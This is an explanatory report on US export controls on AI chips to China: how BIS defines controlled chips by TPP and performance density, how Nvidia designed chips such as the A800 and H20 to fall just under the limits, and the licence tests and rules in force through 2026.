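# US export controls on AI chips: the restrictions on China and the case of Iran

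## What the chip controls are for and how US export law works

The US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that limit who may buy the processors used for advanced artificial intelligence. They date from October 2022 and mainly target China. A company such as Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of these processors, needs a government licence to ship its better products to a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and pursues violators. The first rules also covered chip-making tools, and BIS has since extended the controls to memory and, in November 2026, to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. It has also loosened some controls. Since January 2026, it has been willing to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which it had previously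 refused by default. Iran comes under the same rules, though a much older US embargo already bars nearly all trade with it.

### Why advanced AI takes thousands of chips

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is, in physical terms, a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by running text through it and nudging those numbers, the model's parameters, until its predictions improve. The arithmetic is only multiplication and addition, but there is an enormous amount of it. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or a piece of one) of training text:

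training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta reports that it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That version has 405 billion parameters, and training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI chip, or AI accelerator (a processor built to do this arithmetic very fast), was then the Nvidia H100, which sustains about 400 trillion operations a second on such work. A single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to train the model. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which reduces the time to about ten weeks. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has needed more computation since then.

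The chips also have to work as one machine, exchanging results after every step of training, so they need fast links between them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Ordinary computers, even in large numbers, are a poor substitute. Answering users' questions after training takes accelerators too. Developers call this computing power "compute". In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster described four years of US policy as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies need both to develop frontier models and to deploy them.

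BIS has built the same premise into its rules. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law briefing by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg on a January 2025 rule, describes large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training the most advanced US models.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

AI also depends on data, engineers and factories, and China has plenty of all three. *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 overview by the think tank American Action Forum, identifies compute as one of the few inputs that are both scarce and can be controlled through their supply chain. A few companies in a few countries dominate each stage of the compute supply chain.

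The first step in making a chip is designing it. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited by the American Action Forum, Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent. China's Huawei had a small but growing share. The first controls therefore restricted sales by chip designers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis from a Washington research centre, described restrictions that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China.

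Most of these companies design chips but do not make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading American designs. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines for the finest patterns. The HBM comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The United States, Europe and Japan created 89 percent of the value in the chip-making equipment industry in 2024, according to industry figures that the American Action Forum cites.

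Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but American designs, software and tools are used at almost every stage, and the US government claims legal authority over some foreign goods that depend on them. A law-journal note, *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, gave two conditions for the 2022 controls to work: every high-end chip in the world had some connection to the United States, and China had no home-made substitute of equal quality. The first condition gives the US government its legal reach. The second means that being refused chips sets Chinese firms back, but it is less durable, since every refusal gives those firms another reason to build a substitute. Washington also needs other governments to cooperate, above all the Dutch and the Japanese, because their countries' companies sell tools that American firms do not.

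### From fewer chips to less power

The argument for the controls has four steps: fewer chips reach Chinese developers, the developers have less compute, their models arrive later or are weaker, and China ends up with less military and economic power than it would otherwise have had. Each step rests on an assumption that could fail independently of the others.

The controls reduce China's supply of AI chips only if exporters obey the rules, smuggling stays limited, chips just under the legal limit are much worse than those above it, and Chinese factories cannot make up the difference. The American Action Forum doubts that several of these conditions hold. It argues that enforcers cannot track chips at scale, and that foreign suppliers have had room to fill the gap because US controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia.

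The argument that fewer chips mean less compute assumes that developers use hardware in their own country. A Chinese company can instead rent time on chips in a third country's data centre without importing any. It can also use chips it bought before a rule took effect, which delays the shortage but does not prevent it.

Limiting a developer's compute should delay its progress, by an amount that depends on how efficiently it uses the compute it has. For illustration, if better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a developer with a quarter of its rival's compute reaches that result two years after the rival. The delay is longer if the developer is slow to learn the new methods, and shorter if it can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American Action Forum cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly capable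 models despite limited compute, as a sign that adaptation can offset part of the shortage.

Official documents argue least for the last step, the claim that a country with weaker models will have less power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (December 2024) lists the uses of advanced AI that the bureau feared: rapid response on the battlefield, easier development of cyberweapons and of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and surveillance of minorities and dissidents through face and voice recognition. These uses vary widely in how much compute they need. Help with designing a weapon might require one of the best models available, but face recognition worked on modest hardware years before the controls existed. The economic half of the claim has a similar weakness, because a country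 can gain a lot from year-old models if its businesses adopt them quickly.

Even if all four steps hold, the controls have drawbacks to weigh against the delay. When the US government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed mainly for China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use (NVIDIA, 2025). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), by a law student at Berkeley, weighs such losses against the gains. It concludes that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when officials run them efficiently, and may do more harm than good overall. The American Action Forum is somewhat more favourable. It compares the policy with the Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc, which delayed the bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it, and advises policymakers to expect the same here.

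### What officials have wanted

American officials have given at least three reasons for the controls, and the reasons do not always recommend the same policy.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the most ambitious aim three weeks before the first rules. For years the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In a speech on 16 September 2022, quoted in JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*, Sullivan dropped that standard for foundational technologies such as advanced chips and said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". This made the absolute size of the lead a goal in itself. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, called the change transformational in an interview for ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Under earlier policy, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls*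 (2023), Washington refused sales of chips meant for military use and sales that would cost it its advantage in commercial technology with possible military applications.

The official reason for the rules was narrower. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the first package, agency head Alan Estevez spoke of keeping sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". Sullivan had taken a similar position by October 2024. Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reported that he defended strict controls on technology that confers military advantage and warned against letting trade fall back to the very low levels of the Cold War.

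In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, makes it hard to tell which goods are for a forbidden use. If officials cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones, they have to restrict both. In practice, a policy meant to deny chips to China's military can therefore look much like one meant to hold back Chinese AI in general. By December 2024, BIS was stating the broader goal openly, giving its two primary objectives as slowing China's development of advanced AI with military potential and impairing its domestic chip industry.

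The third reason favours selling chips to China. When the Trump administration let the H20 back into China in the summer of 2025, the White House said it feared that China would otherwise develop its own chips and overtake the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Resumes H20 AI Chip Exports to China*. On this view, a Chinese developer who buys from Nvidia is one fewer customer for Huawei and keeps writing software for American hardware. Two months earlier, the administration had applied the idea only to trusted countries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (May 2025), Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, promised to share American AI with those countries and keep it from adversaries.

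The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to hold back China's chip industry. Biden's officials tried to deny it tools, while Trump's tried to deny it customers, which is hard to do without selling those customers American chips. The two aims also lead to different measures of success. Asia Business Daily reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. People who want the largest possible American lead over China can take this as a sign that fewer good chips are getting through, but it is a serious loss for those who want Chinese buyers to depend on American technology.

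The US has also used the controls for bargaining that has little to do with military risk. Asia Business Daily reports that US negotiators used the H20's return in talks over Chinese exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers need. The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenues to US* (2025) reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China.

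### How the law works

Cremean compares the three US departments that restrict trade. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, which focus on people, companies and money. The State Department licenses weapons. The Commerce Department, through BIS, controls "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have military or similar uses, including AI chips. Under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

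Suppose a dealer in Singapore wants to send a server full of H100s to Shenzhen. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and the server may never have been in the United States. BIS still has jurisdiction, because the foreign direct product rule puts goods made abroad under US control when their makers used certain US technology or tools. The dealer next looks up the classification. For 3A090 the reason for control is "regional stability", and since October 2022 that has meant a licence for China. (For Iran the same entry carries an anti-terrorism control as well.)

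The dealer must then check the destination. The EAR sorts countries into groups, and a rule can apply to a whole group. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. The dealer must also check the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of named organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect in November 2023, BIS has also considered where a buyer's parent company is headquartered. It therefore treats a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore much like the parent.

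Exports that require a licence can still be approved, and officials decide each application under a licence review policy that BIS writes into the regulations. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they start without that presumption. BIS can change policy considerably by switching from one to the other without changing any licence requirement, as it did for the H200 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS said the change was needed to maintain American technological superiority, much the same reason Sullivan had given for tightening the controls.

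BIS can also move fast. The 2018 act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first, so it issues many of these measures as "interim final rules", which take effect at once and are open to comment afterwards. Sometimes the government does not publish a rule at all. Nvidia told investors in a filing that officials had informed it on 9 April 2025 that its H20 chip now needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China (NVIDIA, 2025). By July, Nvidia had announced that the government had promised to grant those licences (Fortune, 2025).

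This flexibility also creates uncertainty for exporters. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and a new control on the parameters of certain advanced models. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. For those eighteen months, exporters were unsure which older requirements had survived. BIS had to confirm in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test of 2023 still applied.

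The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes how Congress and the executive have struggled for decades to balance national security and export competitiveness. Congress has mostly left that balance on AI chips to the executive, but this may change. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 lawmakers were considering limits on chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still pursues both aims. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announces its latest rule, BIS promises to spread American technology around the world and to stop Chinese and other restricted users from reaching it through third countries.

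### The main steps since 2022

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS creates entry 3A090 and requires a licence to send such chips to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the chip limits and extends the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of D:5 companies | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds controls on HBM and on further chip-making tools and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List | Bureau of Industry and Security |
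| 15 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 9 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China | NVIDIA |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| July to August 2025 | The government agrees to H20 sales and begins issuing licences | The Jakarta Post |
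| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that sales to foreign subsidiaries of D:5 companies still need a licence | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires a licence for chips in data centres that give D:5 companies significant remote access | Morrison Foerster |

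## Which chips are controlled and how the limit is measured

Entry 3A090 defines AI chips by numerical thresholds, not by product name. Exporters work out a chip's values from the manufacturer's published figures, and the entry applies to any design that reaches the thresholds, from graphics processors to chips built for a single task. Entry 4A090 covers any general-purpose computer that contains even one such chip. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt computers with a single controlled chip. The bureau refused in its October 2023 rule because exporters could then evade the control by mounting chips in larger products. The bureau does not count network security appliances or DNA sequencers as computers under this entry.

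### The 2022 test and how Nvidia met it

The US government set the first limit in late August 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China its A100 and H100, the company's leading data-centre processors (SiliconANGLE, 2022). The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed were both at least "roughly equivalent" to the A100's.

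Six weeks later, in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that replaced that phrase with figures. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic to and from working memory.

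The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Most AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score either way. BIS gave the example of a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits, which scores 4,800 in both cases. The A100 does 312 trillion at 16 bits, 4 percent over the limit, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s.

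The entry covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, cut the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. The 2022 text also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s. A Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Nvidia then made a similar cut to the H100. AleksandarK's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* reported that this version, the H800, had restrictions like the A800's.

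Slower links between chips slow down training, because chips sit idle until they receive each other's results. The effect was evidently modest, though. Within a year BIS concluded that some chips not covered by its limit could train AI models nearly as well as those that were.

### The October 2023 limits

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the definition of a controlled chip. (One of its replies to commenters in the same document says that it kept the condition, but the new entry does not contain it.) The Bureau of Industry and Security put two measures in its place, total processing performance and performance density. The first is a tidier version of the 2022 score:

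TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule didn't define an "operation" and that companies could reach different totals for the same chip.

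Under BIS's rules, exporters calculate TPP from the highest speed the manufacturer claims, at whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. The rules exclude the larger figure that manufacturers often advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. The speed used is a theoretical peak. The H100's peak at 16 bits is about 989 trillion operations a second, roughly two and a half times what it sustains when training a large model. A measure of sustained speed would be closer to real use, but it would vary with the software and the size of the cluster.

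Because TPP can be added across chips, BIS can also apply it to groups of them. Its November 2026 rule on remote access uses a TPP threshold of 12,000,000 for data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold.

The second measure relates a chip's power to its size:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only processing dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding a cheap die made with older, planar transistors.

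The two measures define two tiers. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's conditions.

| Condition | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first condition | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second condition | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first condition | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second condition | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

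BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that are equally powerful together. If Nvidia had split the H100 design into five equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,200, so a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone would allow all five. But each would also have a fifth of the area, so its density would match the original's and it would still fall in the upper tier. Nvidia would have to split the design into ten to get each chip below a TPP of 1,600 and out of both tiers, and a buyer would then have ten times as many chips to connect.

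The upper tier covers the most powerful data-centre chips, which exporters need a licence to send to China. For data-centre chips in the lower tier, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment to China or another D:5 country. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a licence. Sellers cannot use the exception for military buyers or uses.

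### Data-centre chips and consumer chips

Gaming graphics cards do much the same arithmetic as AI accelerators, but BIS did not want to require a licence for every fast gaming card. 3A090 therefore excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. If their TPP is 4,800 or above, 3A090 covers them, but the seller can use the notification procedure.

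The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, exceeded the limit. In a filing that month, Nvidia listed it among the affected products, along with the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40 and L40S. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* reported the restriction on the card as a ban. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October officials told Nvidia that it already applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as the products affected by the earlier date.

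The L40S and the RTX 4090 use the same chip design, but the rules treat them differently because Nvidia sells the L40S for servers and the RTX 4090 for games. This is a practical way to spare the gaming market, but it relies on the seller's intentions. A buyer can put gaming cards in a server, although their smaller memory and slower links make them a poor choice for training the largest models.

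### Four chips under both tests

The table applies both tests to four chips, using Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
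| October 2022 test | Controlled | Outside: links too slow | Controlled | Outside: too little processing power |
| October 2023 test | 3A090.a, both conditions | 3A090.a, both conditions | 3A090.a, both conditions | Outside both tiers |

The A800 and H800 lost their exemptions because having slower links no longer exempted a chip. The H800 has essentially the same processing power as the H100. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* lists three chips that Nvidia then developed for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2.

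The H20 shows how closely a designer can work to a published limit. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold for the lower tier's first condition. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its density must also be below 3.2 to avoid the second condition, and it is 2.9. Nvidia got the density that low by using an H100-sized die with most of the processing power switched off.

For a data-centre chip made from one advanced die, the 2023 rule sets a practical ceiling just below a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 reaches almost 99 percent of it. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a die of more than 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 860 square millimetres. Above 2,400, the density has to be below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, too large for a single exposure.

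### Why the H20 was still worth buying

The H20's peak processing power is 15 percent of the H100's, so it would take almost seven H20s to match one H100's peak. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that the H20 did not match Nvidia's best chips for training models but was suitable for inference (running a finished model).

Inference speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Generating one token requires about 140 billion operations, which the H20 can do in half a millisecond, but reading the parameters takes it about 17.5 milliseconds at its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. The H100's bandwidth is about 3,350 GB/s, so the same reading takes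 it 21 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 is therefore about a fifth faster, even though it has less computing power.

Processing power matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. In this example the H20 runs out of processing power at about 37 simultaneous users, while the H100 can handle about 300. Long conversations make memory matter more again, because the chip also has to read a separate record of each conversation. The H20 was therefore good for some kinds of inference but poor for training.

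TPP counts only arithmetic, so it does not measure memory performance. The 2022 test also explicitly excluded memory traffic. The restrictions BIS placed on HBM in December 2024 covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 kept its memory advantage.

### The later limits on memory bandwidth

The government first restricted memory bandwidth in a chip of this kind by letter. NVIDIA disclosed in April 2025 that the licence requirement for the H20 also covered any other circuit that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, "or combination thereof". The requirement brought back interconnect bandwidth, the measure BIS had dropped in 2023. Tom's Hardware reported that the government had also restricted AMD's MI308 (*Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, 2025).

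In January 2026, BIS published the terms for considering sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is a form of it). IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that memory bandwidth matters for training too, because it allows larger models and more efficient use of each chip. The two limits determine only which licence applications get the more favourable review.

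The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the 2026 definition of total DRAM bandwidth with redesigns in mind. The total includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package. If a chip reaches distant memory through its links to other chips, the exporter can count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must include it in one of the two figures, so a designer cannot avoid having bandwidth counted by moving the memory.

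BIS also no longer relies on datasheets alone for these sales. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the datasheet figures, including link speed and memory capacity. Applicants must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch.

A chip factory may not know how fast its customer's design will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore has factories presume that an advanced processor belongs in the upper tier, though it leaves the 2023 thresholds unchanged. An approved chip designer can rebut the presumption by vouching for the chip's TPP and density. The factory can also rebut it by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion), a count it can estimate from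 the die's area and its manufacturing process. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers in some countries.

### Fixed limits and discretionary ones

With a fixed threshold, exporters can classify a chip without asking permission, and officials in different offices should reach the same answer. But companies can also design chips to meet it. Nvidia legally met the 2022 test by cutting the feature it could most easily spare, and the 2023 test by cutting processing power while keeping fast memory. Officials care about how useful a chip is for AI, and measures like TPP are a proxy for that, so a company with good engineers will look for whatever the measure leaves out.

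Thresholds also become outdated. The US has restricted computer exports by speed for decades and has had to revise the limits repeatedly. In 2006 the government replaced its formula for calculating computer performance (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). According to one commenter, the limit under the new formula was 29 units by the time of the 2022 chip rule and was about to rise to 70.

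AI chips have improved even faster. The H100 came out two years after the A100 with three times its TPP, and by 2023 a gaming card had exceeded a limit that BIS had set just below the best data-centre chip of 2020. If BIS leaves a limit unchanged, the best chip that China can buy freely falls further behind the best on the market every year. That suits officials who want the largest possible lead, but those who want Chinese developers to stay on American hardware need the limit to rise. BIS promised in 2023 to keep its figures under review. Its rule for factories goes further and schedules increases, raising the transistor limit for chips without HBM from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

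A discretionary limit is harder to design around. The April 2025 letter gave no formula for "combination", so a company that cut both the H20's memory bandwidth and its link speed by a tenth could not be sure that the new chip needed no licence. But the same vagueness makes it hard to plan a product, place factory orders or promise delivery. Nvidia had built the H20 to a published rule and held large stocks when the letter arrived. A company that expects another such change has less reason to make compliant chips.

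Long notice of a fixed rule would help companies plan, but it would also give buyers time to purchase before the rule took effect. When commenters asked for more time in 2022, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese firms acquire important chip-making tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

BIS has tried to combine fixed limits with case-by-case review. The lower tier of 2023 has fixed bounds, but officials can review each proposed sale within it and object. Under the 2026 policy, officials decide case by case on chips below a fixed ceiling. Neither removes the incentive to redesign, since companies can still design chips that fall just below a tier's lower bound. The H20 did, so Nvidia could sell it in China without notifying BIS until the government sent its letter.

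## Who may not buy or rent controlled chips

A chip's TPP and performance density determine whether it is controlled. The sale of a controlled chip needs a licence if any one of four BIS tests applies. These concern the destination, the organisations taking part, the use of the chip and the headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent company. For example, an exporter can send an H100 to a carmaker in Japan without a licence, but needs one to send it to a university in Shenzhen. Since November 2026, it can also matter who rents time on the chip after the buyer installs it.

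### The four tests

The destination test covered only China at first. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to most of the countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 lists those that raise missile technology concerns. The test then covered 45 countries, including most of the Middle East, according to Hawkins in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, June 2026). Singapore and Malaysia were not among them.

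Exporters also check the names in each transaction against the Entity List. Sellers usually need a licence to send a listed organisation anything subject to the EAR, even ordinary goods that other customers can buy freely. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) counted 143 additions to the list in 2025, the last in October, and none in the first half of 2026, during a trade truce between Washington and Beijing. The list works only against names that BIS already knows, so a listed company can set up a new firm under another name, which officials then have to find.

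The end-use test applies when an exporter knows that chips are meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use or supercomputers in China and some other countries. Under the EAR, being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable counts as knowledge, so a seller who ignores obvious warning signs is still liable. The test is much less effective against a buyer who lies convincingly.

The headquarters test deals with Chinese companies that buy abroad. Since 17 November 2023, it has covered any buyer whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, so a Beijing group's Malaysian subsidiary is covered even if the group owns it through a holding company in Singapore. BIS does not have to accuse the buyer of anything or know its name in advance.

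The January 2026 relaxation for the H200 was narrower than this test, because BIS (2026) offered case-by-case review only for end users located in China and Macau. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than in Malaysia.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

These tests matter only if the chip is subject to US law. Goods made in the United States are subject to the EAR wherever they go. So are foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, called the *de minimis* threshold, which is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few, including Iran. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan might meet neither condition, even if an American company designed it.

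The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some chips made abroad. BIS wrote a version for advanced computing in October 2022. Whether that version covers a chip depends on how the manufacturer made it, what kind of chip it is and where it is going.

A chip counts as a direct product if the manufacturer used certain American software or technology to make it. It also counts if it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment was made with such technology. TSMC's advanced factories rely on American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so chips made there qualify even if they contain no American parts. The chip must also fall under one of the listed entries, such as 3A090.

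The last condition has changed most. In 2022 the destination had to be China. In 2023 BIS added the other restricted countries and buyers anywhere whose parent company is in a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the scope to the whole world, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it removed most of that rule in November 2026. An H100 in Osaka is therefore subject to the EAR even though nobody needed a licence to send it there. US rules can also apply if the owner later resells the chip or changes its use.

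BIS had already applied a similar rule in 2020 to chips that Huawei designed, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. TSMC had strong reason to comply because it depends on American tools and customers. A small, newly registered trading company has much less to lose, so the rule gives BIS legal authority over its sales but little practical control.

### The suspended rule on affiliates

BIS has also tried to make it harder for listed organisations to buy through companies they own. On 29 September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed organisations own at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. The rule adds together the shares of different listed organisations, so it covers a company if one listed firm owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

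Parker Poe warned in *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) that the rule would require software and cloud companies to trace their customers' ownership even for the least sensitive goods. No commercial screening tool could add up ownership stakes across the different government lists. European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might forbid exporters from collecting the data they needed.

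The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. On 9 October 2025 China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended those restrictions and BIS suspended the rule for a year, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes. BIS later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

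At the same time, Xinhua reported in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) that China's commerce ministry would extend the suspension of its own controls on those entities by two months, in line with the latest round of trade talks. The matching dates suggest that the rule's return depends more on those talks than on how often listed companies buy through affiliates.

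The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The test does not cover some cases, such as a 50-50 joint venture in Germany between a listed Chinese firm and a German partner.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

These ownership tests don't cover a buyer who has no Chinese owner but resells or rents chips to Chinese companies. In its last week, the Biden administration tried to address this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide and exempting the cases it trusted.

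The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first held the United States and fewer than twenty partners, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there could import chips with few limits, but for certain transactions the recipient had to promise not to transfer the chips outside the group. That promise also covered renting out access to them, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The third tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Every other country was in the second.

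Each second-tier country had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to 50,000 chips at 15,800 TPP each, roughly the H100's score. A government could double its country's quota by giving Washington certain assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the quota, and data-centre companies that met security standards could apply for separate allowances.

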